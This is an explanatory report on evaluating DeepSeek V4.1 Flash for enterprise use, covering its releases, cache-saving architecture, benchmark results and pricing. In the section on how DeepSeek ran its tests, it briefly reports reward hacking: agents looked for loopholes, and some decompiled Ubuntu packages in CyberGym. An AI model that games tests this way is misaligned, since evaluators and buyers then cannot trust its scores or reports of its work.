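# Evaluating DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for enterprise use: performance, compatibility and total cost

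## The September 2026 release and the advice to test before adopting

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a large language model from DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China. DeepSeek released it on 10 September 2026, began selling access the same day, and published its weights, or parameters (the trained numbers that make up the model), so that anyone can download and run it (DeepSeek, 2026). The model takes in text and images and writes text. It has 552 billion backbone parameters and, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), another 196 billion in an attached memory module called Engram. A single request can hold up to one million tokens. Tokens are the units of text that models read and write, each roughly a short word or part of one, and companies charge by the token.

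The price was low and DeepSeek's own test scores were high, but writers covering AI for business readers responded with some caution. Between them, they said companies should check three things before adopting the model: how it performs against other low-cost models, whether it works with their existing tools, and what it costs in total, including expenses beyond the listed price.

### One agent request, step by step

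Most of the advice concerns agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and continuing until a task is done. The software that runs the loop is called the harness, and examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenCode. When a developer asks an agent to find and fix the fault behind a failing test in the company's billing software, for example, the harness combines its standing instructions, a description of the available tools (open a file, run a command) and the developer's request into a prompt and sends it to the model.

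The model handles the request in two stages. During prefill it reads the prompt, and during decode it writes an answer one token at a time, in this case perhaps a call to open the file that calculates invoices. V4.1 Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Each token goes to six of 384 "experts", or blocks of parameters, plus one that all tokens share, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the vLLM project, which makes a widely used program for running models. The parameters used for one token, called active parameters, total 8 billion in prefill and 16 billion in decode. A reasoning effort setting from 1 to 100 controls how much the model thinks before it answers, and higher settings use more output tokens.

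The harness now opens the invoice file, adds its contents to the end of the conversation and sends everything back, including the standing instructions. To avoid processing all of that from scratch in every round, the server keeps a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already read. If the second request begins with the same tokens as the first, the server reuses the results for those tokens and runs prefill only on what is new. DeepSeek and its competitors charge far less for this cached input. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) describes an agent that carries 500,000 tokens of unchanging material through 100 requests, for a total of 50 million tokens of cached input, not counting anything the model reads for the first time.

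### Releases from April to November 2026

V4.1 Flash was the fourth in a quick series of releases. Muller (2026) reported the first for the German broadcaster DW in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists the dates of the others and also covers an experimental vision model from August that V4.1 Flash soon replaced.

| Date in 2026 | Release | What was new |
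|---|---|---|
| 24 April | V4 preview | A larger Pro version and a cheaper Flash version |
| 31 July | V4 Flash 0731 | Same architecture and size as the Flash preview, with the last phase of training redone |
| 13 August | V4 Pro 0813 | The finished version of the larger model |
| 10 September | V4.1 Flash | New architecture; reads images as well as text |
| 17 October | V4.1 Flash 1017 | New weights on the September architecture |

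V4.1 Flash differs from V4 Flash more than its name suggests. V4 Flash had 284 billion parameters and handled only text, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. V4.1 Flash has nearly twice as many parameters in its backbone alone. Test results for V4 Flash are therefore weak evidence of how V4.1 Flash will perform, and a company that bought hardware for the older model cannot assume the newer one will fit on it.

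October's update was much smaller. According to vLLM, it changed only the weights and kept the same architecture, configuration and prompt format. DeepSeek (2026) announced better scores, faster task completion and shorter outputs, all based on its own testing. The date of an evaluation now matters because measurements from September apply to the launch version, which DeepSeek replaced on its own service on 17 October.

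DeepSeek said in September that a larger model, V4.1 Pro, would follow, but it gave no date and had not listed a release in its change log by mid-November. On 8 November the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) that limited testing had begun. The evidence was thin. A developer of the agent program LobeHub had given 50 private tasks to the model that DeepSeek was then serving as V4 Pro. It passed 32, compared with 24 for the August version, and the site inferred that DeepSeek was testing V4.1 Pro under the old name.

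### Who advised what

The most direct advice came on launch day from Doets (2026), in *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, on the website of the firm DataNorth. Doets advised readers to try the model on their own code repository and with their own harness before moving any traffic to it, and to measure cost per completed task first, ahead of price per token.

The argument for testing first rests on figures that DeepSeek published. On one coding benchmark, the model scored 74.2 in the most favourable of eight harnesses and 65.6 under Codex. If the harness alone can move a score by nearly nine points, a company that uses Codex has little reason to expect the headline result. Doets is DataNorth's online marketer, so the post also promotes the firm, but that doesn't weaken the point about harnesses.

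Doets also thought that teams running coding agents in volume, over long prompts, had good reason to test the model immediately. He considered it the wrong choice for a research assistant that has to answer hard factual questions. That second judgement is slightly out of date, because it drew on scores from the launch version and DeepSeek has since reported better ones.

Other writers that week did not advise readers to test the model. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* said that the outlet had not verified DeepSeek's figures, and left open whether independent testing would confirm them. Franzen, writing for VentureBeat, warned that comparing uncached input prices can hide one of the fastest-growing parts of an agent's bill. He cited VentureBeat's July survey of 170 companies with more than 100 employees, in which 47% said they rigorously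 tracked the costs and returns of their AI computing. The figure was 56% among those running AI in production at scale. Many buyers would therefore have no reliable cost for their present model to compare with a new one's. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026), an item in a newsletter that its publisher drafts with AI, suggested only that Western businesses note the lower costs and watch how many customers DeepSeek wins, though customer numbers would not show whether the model can do a particular company's work.

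Gartner, a research and advisory firm, had already written about the V4 models after the July release. Its *First Take* recommended that companies add DeepSeek V4 to the open-weight models they evaluate, starting with work that is not critical to the business, such as producing synthetic data or analysing internal documents. It cautioned that the models need hardware that supports a compact four-bit number format, that their complicated attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones) might require custom code, and that the best proprietary models were still ahead. But it also recommended V4 Flash as the main engine for high-volume agent work, with a stronger model taking over when Flash gets stuck.

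Gartner's note was not about V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek has since replaced the hybrid attention mechanism that concerned Gartner, so companies would need to check whether their software supports the new one. These are also separate opinions from a marketer, some journalists and a research firm, not an official recommendation.

### What a test would have to answer

The advice raises three questions that could be answered with evidence. How often does V4.1 Flash produce a usable result on the company's own tasks, and how often do other low-cost models do so under the same conditions? Does V4.1 Flash work with the company's existing harness and tools, and if not, what would have to change? What is the total cost of each usable result?

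A company needs to test the model on its own work, because DeepSeek's claim in its technical report that the model can complete "over 95% of real-world tasks" does not establish how well it will perform for a particular buyer. In the billing example, a fair trial would give each model the same copy of the code, the same harness and the same limits on time and money. It would also repeat each task, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. In the LobeHub test, according to 快科技, the two versions of V4 Pro performed similarly when a single success was enough, but a gap appeared when the model had to complete a task three times in a row.

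Compatibility problems can make a trial fail however well the model reasons. For example, the run fails if the model writes its request to open the invoice file in a form that the harness cannot interpret. Doets found one compatibility problem in the release, which has no chat template in the usual format (a standard file that tells other software how to lay out a conversation for the model). Anyone running the weights has to build prompts with DeepSeek's own script or toolkit instead.

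The most useful measure of cost is the cost per accepted task, which is all spending on attempts and on checking them, divided by the number of results good enough to use. This is slightly stricter than the cost per completed task that Doets proposed, because an agent can complete a task by reporting the billing fault as repaired when the repair is wrong. The total includes the half hour a developer spends discovering the error, as well as the tokens.

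### Three ways to obtain the model

The answers also depend on who runs the model. The simplest option is DeepSeek's API, which lets a company's software send requests to DeepSeek's servers, with the company paying by the token. The company requests a model named deepseek-flash, and DeepSeek decides which version that name refers to. On 17 October, DeepSeek switched it to the October version without changing the name or the price. DeepSeek can also change its plans at short notice. It announced that V4 Pro requests would go to V4.1 Flash, then kept V4 Pro running.

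Since 13 November, DeepSeek's API has also offered web search, file reading and an optional safety check, none of which are part of the model's weights. A company that tests the model with these features on and then moves to another supplier will have to replace them.

The second route is to use another host, a company that runs the open weights on its own servers and sells access. DeepSeek's permissive MIT licence allows this. Each host sets its own prices and conditions. NVIDIA, for example, offers the older V4 Flash 0731 as a trial service under its own terms. Prices can differ greatly for cached input, the repeated text that makes up most of what agents send. According to VentureBeat's *How DeepSeek's radical architecture is shattering Silicon Valley's token moat*, Western cloud companies charge 87 times as much as DeepSeek in China for cached input to the V4 models. That figure does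 not cover V4.1 Flash, but a similar gap would change the bill for an agent that sends the same instructions and files a hundred times. Tests on DeepSeek's API therefore don't show a buyer what the same work would cost on a Western host.

The third route is self-hosting, or running the weights on hardware the company owns or rents. DeepSeek distributes them on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, which also has ready-made commands for starting the model in common serving programs. The company can choose the launch version or the October version and keep it indefinitely, so it can repeat a test months later on an identical model. Its source code need not leave its own systems. But it pays for the hardware even when the agents are idle, and its engineers have to get the prompt format and serving software right.

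At launch, DeepSeek published neither a minimum hardware requirement nor a speed in tokens per second, an omission that Doets called strange for a release built around efficiency. DeepSeek did invite anyone planning a deployment of 2,000 GPUs, the processors that run such models, to get in touch, but that figure doesn't indicate how much hardware one company would need for its own developers.

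## Why the model is cheap to run, according to its technical report

DeepSeek designed V4.1 Flash for agents that read far more than they write, like the one in the billing example. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the two main obstacles to cheaper service are the computation that prefill requires and the space and bandwidth that KV caches take up. The report describes the launch version, but the October version shares its design.

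### Reading a prompt with half the layers

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token. In most models, each layer also computes keys and values from its own hidden states and stores them in the KV cache, which the model uses when later tokens attend to earlier ones. The server therefore has to run the prompt through every layer before the model can generate any output, because the top layers' keys and values can't be computed until the prompt has passed through the layers below.

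The first 20 of V4.1 Flash's 40 layers form an encoder, and the last 20 form a decoder. The decoder's main cache, which covers the whole prompt, is computed from the encoder's final output. In simplified notation, the entries for a decoder layer *l* are *C*ₗ = *H*₂₀*W*ₗ, where *H*₂₀ is the hidden state after layer 20 and *W*ₗ is a set of learned weights. A conventional model would use the layer's own hidden state in place of *H*₂₀. Once a prompt token has passed through layer 20, the server can compute its decoder cache entries with a multiplication that takes little compute, and for nearly all prompt tokens it can stop there. DeepSeek adapted the idea from YOCO, an earlier design in which the upper layers use the lower layers' cache directly.

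When the model generates text, each new token still goes through all 40 layers, so decode uses twice as many active parameters as prefill.

### Replaying the last 128 tokens

The decoder cannot skip the whole prompt, because every layer also has a sliding window, a second form of attention that covers only the 128 most recent tokens. Each window takes its keys and values from its own layer's hidden states, so the server has to run some prompt tokens through the decoder to fill the windows with the end of the prompt before the model starts to write.

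An exact result would require running the last 2,560 tokens of the prompt, because the top layer's window covers 128 tokens, each of which depends on another 128 in the layer below, and so on down through 20 layers. DeepSeek instead uses a shortcut it calls bounded replay, which runs only the last 128 tokens and ignores local attention to anything before them.

Bounded replay is most useful when a small amount of new text follows a long cached conversation. Suppose the billing agent opens an invoice file of 2,000 tokens. If one token passing through one layer counts as one step, a conventional 40-layer model would take 80,000 steps to read the file. The encoder of V4.1 Flash takes 40,000. An exact replay through the decoder would add 51,200, which is more than the encoder saves, while bounded replay adds 2,560. For a prompt of 100,000 new tokens, V4.1 Flash does roughly half the work of the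 conventional model with either replay method.

The decoder starts from approximate values, but DeepSeek reports "only a negligible impact on response quality". DeepSeek simulated the same replay in the last phase of training so that the model could adapt to it.

### How the cache shrinks to 890 bytes per token

DeepSeek made the cache smaller by having layers share cache entries and by storing each entry in fewer bits. Splitting the layers does not make it smaller. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) finds that a plain version of the split-layer design needs as much cache memory as an ordinary model.

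V4 Flash had 43 layers, and all but the first two kept their own main cache, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the earlier models. About half of those layers merged every four tokens into one entry, and the others merged every 128. In V4.1 Flash, only four layers produce main cache entries. vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists them as layers 2, 8, 14 and 20, counting from zero. The first two layers have only a sliding window, and each of the other 34 reads the entries of the nearest producing layer below it.

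The three producing layers in the encoder merge two tokens into one entry, and the one in the decoder keeps an entry for every token. Each entry has a main part, which attention uses, and a smaller index part for searching. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so small groups of numbers share a one-byte scaling factor. These settings reproduce DeepSeek's figure exactly:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
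|---|---|---|
| Entries per token | 3 × ½ + 1 | 2.5 |
| Main part of an entry | 512 numbers at 4 bits, plus 32 scaling factors | 288 bytes |
| Index part of an entry | 128 numbers at 4 bits, plus 4 scaling factors | 68 bytes |
| Main cache per token | 2.5 × (288 + 68) | 890 bytes |

A maximum-length prompt (1,048,576 tokens) therefore takes up about 0.93 GB, plus a small fixed amount for the sliding windows. V4 Flash needs roughly four times as much. About half of the improvement comes from storing fewer entries per token, 2.5 instead of a little over five, and the rest comes from storing the main part in four bits instead of eight. The agent in Franzen's example, with 500,000 tokens of unchanging material, would need 445 MB.

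### Choosing what to attend to

Attending to a million entries for every new token would be slow. Both generations of the model therefore use an indexer, a small component that scores the entries so that attention can focus on the 512 highest-scoring ones. V4.1 Flash runs the indexer less often because most layers reuse a lower layer's selection.

The decoder's first layer scores every position in the context and marks up to 2,048 promising blocks of eight neighbouring positions. Four later layers make new selections but search only those blocks, which contain at most 16,384 positions, and the remaining 15 layers do no searching. By DeepSeek's count, lengthening the context from about 4,000 tokens to a million increases the arithmetic for each generated token by only a quarter. DeepSeek counted operations rather than measuring time, and gave less weight to those on four-bit and eight-bit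 numbers because they need less computing.

The narrower search can miss a detail the model needs. If an old discount rule that explains the billing fault lies 600,000 tokens back and the first decoder layer leaves it out of the pool, no later decoder layer can select it. DeepSeek saw no systematic loss of ability in its internal tests, but it says selection errors and approximate replay could cause failures in conditions it has not tested. A company planning to use very long prompts should therefore test the model on some tasks that depend on a single detail far back in the text.

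### Why the copy on disk falls to one eighth

Providers also keep caches on solid-state drives so that a customer can resume a conversation later. To resume, the server needs the main entries and the contents of the sliding windows at the point where the new text begins. Because the windows are uncompressed and every layer has one, saving them for every token of a V4 conversation would take about eight times as much space as the main entries, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. If the provider saved none of them, V4 Flash would have to reprocess 5,504 tokens (128 for each of its 43 layers) to recover them exactly.

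For the V4 models, DeepSeek compromised by saving the windows only at the end of each prompt and each answer, but they still filled nearly half of the disk cache. For V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek stopped saving the windows to disk, which removes almost half of the data. The remaining main entries are a quarter of their former size, so the disk cache shrinks to about one eighth of what it was.

The windows now go into a pool that uses 10% of each server's ordinary memory. They last only minutes there, which is long enough for most agents in the middle of a job. The main entries stay on disk for at least 72 hours. If a developer returns to the billing agent the next morning, only the windows will be gone, and the server will rebuild them approximately by replaying 128 tokens.

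The rebuilt values depend on where the cached text ended, so the same prompt can lead to slightly different calculations from one run to the next. This is another reason to repeat each task in a trial.

DeepSeek published little data on how much these shortcuts reduce quality. The technical report calls the losses negligible or marginal, but it has no ablations for them (tests that compare the model with and without one component). The closest evidence is a comparison of base models, before the final phase of training. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, V4.1 Flash scored 45.2, V4 Flash 44.7 and V4 Pro 51.5. So the new model matched its direct predecessor with a much smaller cache. But it is about twice as large and was trained on more text, which could mask a loss from sharing entries. DeepSeek introduced the four-bit main cache and the restricted search only after that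 stage, so these scores don't reflect their effects.

### Engram, the lookup memory

Names and stock phrases mean much the same thing wherever they appear, yet an ordinary model uses several layers to recognize "Alexander", "the" and "Great" as one name. Engram lets the model look up such phrases in a table. It converts the last two, three and four tokens into addresses, fetches the numbers stored there and adds them to the hidden state. A learned gate reduces their influence when they don't fit the context.

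V4.1 Flash has two Engram modules, in its second and fifteenth layers, with 98 billion parameters each. They add very little computation because the model reads only 48 rows of their tables for each token, about 12 kilobytes. The row addresses depend only on the text, so the server can keep the tables in ordinary memory and fetch the rows before the model uses them. A company that runs the model on its own servers still needs about 183 GiB of space for the tables.

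Engram does have published ablations, though on smaller models. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) used equal computation to train two models of 27 billion parameters, one with Engram and one that used the same parameters for more experts. The Engram model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard. When the researchers switched the memory off after training, the model kept only 29% of its score on the trivia test TriviaQA but 93% on a reading comprehension test. These figures are a rough guide because the model hadn't learned to work without the memory, but they suggest that Engram holds much of the factual knowledge and that the rest of the network does most of the processing of text in the prompt.

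They also tested speed with a 100-billion-parameter table in ordinary memory. An NVIDIA H800 GPU processed 1.9% fewer tokens per second on a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.8% fewer on an 8-billion-parameter one. Neither model was a mixture of experts, and the texts were at most 1,024 tokens long. The result supports fetching rows in advance, but it isn't enough to predict the delay in V4.1 Flash, which is far larger and has two modules.

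### DSpark, the draft model

Normally a model has to run once for every token it writes. DSpark is a small draft model that guesses the next five tokens, which the full model then checks in a single run. The full model accepts guesses up to the first one that fails and adds a token of its own. The rule for accepting guesses leaves the probabilities of the output unchanged, so in principle the extra speed costs nothing in quality. The average time per token is

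(time to draft + time to check) ÷ tokens gained per round.

Drafting all five tokens at once is fast but can mix up two plausible phrases, turning "of course" and "no problem" into "of problem". DSpark therefore adjusts each guess to the one before it. It also estimates how likely each guess is to pass the server's check, and a busy server checks fewer doubtful guesses.

The benefit depends on how predictable the text is. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on several small models, using drafts of seven tokens. On Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the method gained an average of 5.6 tokens per round in mathematics and 5.1 in code, but only 3.5 in open-ended chat. A coding agent should therefore benefit more than a chatbot.

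The researchers also measured DSpark on DeepSeek's live traffic, using the preview version of V4 Flash. DSpark produced each user's text 60% to 85% faster than an older drafter that guessed one token at a time, at the same total server output. This is the best speed evidence for any part of the design because it comes from real requests. However, it doesn't show an advantage of V4.1 Flash over V4 Flash, which had DSpark within about two weeks of its April preview. DeepSeek published no comparable speed for V4.1 Flash.

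### Which workloads benefit

Active parameters give a rough idea of where the savings fall. V4 Flash uses 13 billion for every token, against 8 billion for reading and 16 billion for writing in V4.1 Flash, so reading costs about 38% less and writing about 23% more. Multiplying tokens by active parameters gives the following totals for three invented jobs:

| Job | New tokens read | Tokens written | V4 Flash (trillions) | V4.1 Flash (trillions) | Change |
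|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a long document | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,326 | 832 | −37% |
| Open a file and choose the next step | 2,000 | 500 | 32.5 | 24 | −26% |
| Write a long text from a short brief | 1,000 | 20,000 | 273 | 328 | +20% |

By this measure, V4.1 Flash does less computation than V4 Flash when the new text it reads is more than three fifths as long as the text it writes. The measure leaves out attention, which adds more computation to V4 Flash as the context grows, so V4.1 Flash might do better on the third job with a very long context. It also leaves out cached input, which the server doesn't process again. For cached input, V4.1 Flash saves storage, so the provider can hold more conversations on the same GPUs and keep each one on disk in about an eighth of the space. Agents that repeatedly return to the same long context benefit from both.

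Higher reasoning effort makes the model more expensive to run, because the model generates its reasoning as output tokens. DeepSeek tested effort settings from 25 to 100 and found that the highest used about 2.5 times as many output tokens as the lowest. The success rate on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 66.0% to 74.2%. Settings of 60 to 80 gave most of the benefit for less than half the tokens of the maximum. A company that leaves the setting at 100 for routine work therefore loses some of the savings from the model's design.

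Other hosts may not achieve the same savings. The split between encoder and decoder comes with the weights, but the disk cache and its 72-hour lifetime are features of DeepSeek's own service. The figure of 890 bytes per token also depends on the serving software. On NVIDIA's H200, vLLM reports room for about 20 million tokens in 38.5 GiB of cache per GPU, or roughly 2,070 bytes per token. Storing the cache in eight bits would explain part of the difference, and vLLM's commands for NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs select an eight-bit format.

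Customers pay the listed price, so a host that serves V4.1 Flash cheaply can keep the savings as profit. A low price for cached input reduces a customer's bill only if their requests reuse the cache.

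## DeepSeek's own benchmark results against rival models

DeepSeek compared V4.1 Flash with six other models on 19 benchmarks, though not every model has a score on every test. The six are Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two open-weight models from Chinese companies (Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3), and DeepSeek's own V4 Pro and V4 Flash. The scores in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* are for the launch version.

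### How DeepSeek ran the tests

DeepSeek set reasoning effort to 100 for every score in the comparison. API customers get that setting only if they choose "max"; "high" and "low" correspond to 75 and 50. DeepSeek set temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 1.0. It ran each task in the coding test DeepSWE eight times and each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times, then reported the average success rate. Agents had up to 500 rounds per task and a context of one million tokens.

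For most of the coding tests, DeepSeek used DeepSeek Harness in Minimal mode, which gives the model a single tool for running commands. It used mini-SWE for DeepSWE to match that test's official setup. For the image tests, it used Claude Code with a context of 512,000 tokens. AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam, two tests of general agent work, have their own harnesses.

DeepSeek trained V4.1 Flash specifically for the different configurations of its own harness, as Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*. The model scored 90.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in that harness and 84.1 under Codex. The lower score would put it behind all five rivals in the table below.

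DeepSeek also tracked its scores on DeepSWE and several other coding benchmarks during training. That is normal practice, and DeepSeek says it trained on tasks it generated itself. But a developer that watches a benchmark while deciding how to continue training can end up with a model slightly better suited to the benchmark than to other work.

Another risk is reward hacking, where an agent gets credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by finding the official fix in the project's history. DeepSeek restricted internet access, removed the Git histories (records of past code changes) and cleared stored build files that might contain answers. It still saw agents look for loopholes. In CyberGym, a security test, some decompiled core Ubuntu Linux packages to find vulnerabilities. DeepSeek does not say how often this happened or whether it discarded those runs.

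The rivals' scores are the weakest part of the comparison because DeepSeek doesn't say where it got them. It presents them as results at maximum effort, without specifying the harness, the number of attempts or who ran the tests. In the security tests, Opus 5 has no score on CyberGym and Kimi K3 has none on ExploitGym, although anyone could buy access to both models. These gaps suggest that DeepSeek copied at least some figures from other publications, though scores could also be missing because the models refused the tasks.

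Where the scores come from matters because the test setup can change a result by more than the differences between models. Vals AI, a company that runs its own model evaluations, measured 74.53% for V4.1 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 16 points below DeepSeek's figure. DeepSeek's largest lead over a rival's best score is less than a third of that gap.

### The scores

The table covers nine of the 19 tests. All figures are percentages except those for NL2Repo-Bench, which are scores out of 100.

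| Test | What the model has to do | V4.1 Flash | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Complete a software engineering task | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 62.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Finish a job using typed commands | 90.6 | 89.1 | 88.8 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Finish harder jobs, many needing scientific expertise | 31.2 | 51.8 | 39.9 | 12.6 | 37.9 | 12.4 |
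| AutomationBench | Automate office workflows | 54.8 | 50.3 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 43.2 |
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a whole program from scratch | 20.3 | 37.0 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 19.0 | 15.5 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Turn a written description into a code repository | 65.4 | 75.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 61.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 90.9 | 93.4 | 94.1 | 92.9 | 88.1 | 92.4 |
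| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 36.8 | 56.3 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 42.0* | 42.7* |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer the same questions with the help of tools | 63.9 | 63.6 | – | 59.8 | 62.5 | 60.0 |

\* Text questions only. V4.1 Flash scored 39.1 on those.

The NL2Repo-Bench score of 65.4 is uncertain, because AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF*, a page that reproduces DeepSeek's launch description of the model, lists 64.0 instead. V4.1 Flash ranks second to Opus 5 with either score.

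### Narrow leads and wide gaps

DeepSeek concludes that V4.1 Flash can match the leading closed models (those without published weights) "on the vast majority of benchmarks". That looks generous given DeepSeek's own results. Of the 19 tests, 17 include a score for Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and V4.1 Flash beats the better of the two on six and trails on 11.

The leads are also much smaller than the gaps. The widest lead is 4.5 points, on AutomationBench. The leads on DeepSWE (0.2 points) and Humanity's Last Exam with tools (0.3 points) are ties by the standard DeepSeek used for its base models, which treated scores within 0.3 points of each other as equivalent. Seven of the 11 gaps are about ten points or more, including 20.6 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 16.7 on ProgramBench.

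The model does well at routine agent work but falls behind when a job is very long or needs specialist knowledge. DeepSeek likewise considers it capable of everyday coding and office work but behind much larger models on scientific agent tasks.

Part of the weakness is factual recall. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, the base version of V4.1 Flash scored 42.3, according to the page that AMAImedia copied. The base version of V4 Flash scored 30.1, and the base version of V4 Pro, which has about three times as many backbone parameters as V4.1 Flash, scored 55.2. DeepSeek describes the base versions of V4.1 Flash and V4 Pro as comparable in world knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with this 13-point difference. V4.1 Flash scored slightly higher than V4 Pro on two tests of writing code.

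Tools make up for much of this. They raised the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam by 27 points and Opus 5's by seven. DeepSeek doesn't specify which tools it allowed, but if they included web search, the model could look up facts it had not memorised. The billing agent from the earlier example would find most of what it needs in the company's code, but if the fault depended on an obscure tax rule, the agent would be safer if it could look the rule up.

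V4.1 Flash also had mixed results on the security and image tests. It led on CyberGym with 88.1, against 84.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on ExploitGym, where agents must turn vulnerabilities into working attacks, it scored 15.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.7. On all three image tests, it scored above Kimi K3 and below Opus 5. On Chartography, which tests how well models read professional charts, V4.1 Flash scored 78.9, Opus 5 scored 84.0 and Kimi K3 scored 68.1.

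DeepSeek also tried to improve results on long jobs by running several copies of the model as a team. On 172 ProgramBench tasks, a team reached its best success rate, 30.0%, with an eight-hour limit, compared with 20.4% for a single agent. With a one-hour limit, the difference was less than one percentage point. These results are preliminary, and DeepSeek compared the best team setup it had found with the best single-agent one. Because it gave both the same amount of time rather than the same number of tokens, the team might still cost more per success.

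### When a test stops separating models

Terminal-Bench 2.1 barely separates the six models in the table, which all score between 87.9 and 90.6. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, their scores range from 12.4 to 51.8. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, for example, are a tenth of a point apart on the older test and 25 points apart on the newer one.

A test becomes less useful for comparing models when all of them find most of its tasks easy. If every strong model can solve 85 of a test's 100 tasks, and another seven defeat every model because of unclear instructions or faulty checks, only eight tasks can affect the ranking. A model that is much better at difficult work can then lead the other strong models by at most eight points.

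The order can then be due to chance. If a model has a 90% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, its score in a single run will typically be about three points too high or too low. Averaging three runs reduces the typical error to about 1.7 points, which is still more than V4.1 Flash's 1.5-point lead over Opus 5. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide, but that result is not a sound basis for choosing between the two.

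DeepSeek itself warns that standard benchmarks are reaching saturation and that similar scores do not mean V4.1 Flash matches the leading closed systems on the hardest work. Its model scored 100% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, so that test cannot measure further improvement.

The newer tests are therefore better for ranking models. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*, a page from the model evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, bases its overall score partly on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Humanity's Last Exam and leaves out Terminal-Bench 2.1. But a saturated test can still be useful to a buyer. If a company's work resembles the older tasks, it has good reason to compare costs next, because several models can do nearly all of those tasks.

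### Mostly expensive rivals

Most of the rival models in DeepSeek's comparison cost far more than V4.1 Flash. In the September price list compiled by Franzen, a million output tokens cost $25 with Opus 5, $20 with GPT-5.6 Sol, $15 with Kimi K3 and $4.40 with GLM-5.3. V4.1 Flash cost $1.20 at peak hours and half that at other times.

The same list includes several models in V4.1 Flash's price range that DeepSeek left out of its comparison. MiniMax-M3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna each cost $1.20 for output, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Flash cost $0.30. DeepSeek also left out Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which at $3.75 was cheaper than GLM-5.3.

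The comparison is useful to a company that already pays for Opus 5 and is considering a much cheaper model for routine coding. A tie on DeepSWE would be a very good result for that company. The comparison is almost no help in choosing between V4.1 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna.

DeepSeek also left the strongest models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, out of its published results. It says in its conclusion that V4.1 Flash "closely approaches" both, but without their scores readers can't tell how close it comes. It acknowledges that a gap remains on the most difficult tasks.

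The comparison with V4 Pro mattered immediately to DeepSeek's customers because DeepSeek planned to send their V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash. In its launch announcement, DeepSeek said that tests by "multiple parties", which it did not name, put the new model ahead on performance, cost and speed. DeepSeek's own table supports the performance claim for agents, with V4.1 Flash beating V4 Pro on every agent test in the full comparison, including by 11.5 points on DeepSWE and 18.8 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. But V4 Pro scores higher on GPQA Diamond and, without tools, on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, so a company that used it to answer expert questions had reason to object to the switch.

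### The October version

The October weights improved two of the launch version's weakest results. Scores rose from 31.2 to 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and from 36.8 to 42.6 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, according to vLLM's guide, which repeats DeepSeek's figures.

If the September scores for the rivals are comparable, the October version overtook GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and cut the gap with Opus 5 by more than half, from 20.6 points to 9.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, it nearly caught up with Kimi K3 but is still 13.7 points behind Opus 5. The 11-point gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is better evidence of progress than a small gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 would be, because scores on 4.0 are still far from the ceiling.

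DeepSeek reported that the new version produces shorter outputs, which would lower the bill because the price per token did not change. In its note of 17 October, DeepSeek charts success on DeepSWE against cost per task, which is more useful to a buyer than a success rate alone. However, DeepSeek measured both with mini-swe-v2, and a harness that sends longer instructions or more tool descriptions would produce different costs.

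DeepSeek optimised the October version for DeepSeek Harness and Tencent's CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy, among others. It recommends a recent version of DeepSeek Harness for the best results. A company comparing the September and October weights should therefore use the same harness version for both, or it could mistake an improvement in the harness for one in the model.

DeepSeek also changed the training to put more emphasis on building complete projects. Its examples include a racing game and a 3D model of the Forbidden City. DeepSeek chose these examples itself, and they have little in common with enterprise work such as fixing a fault in old billing software.

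### What a buyer can take from a developer's tests

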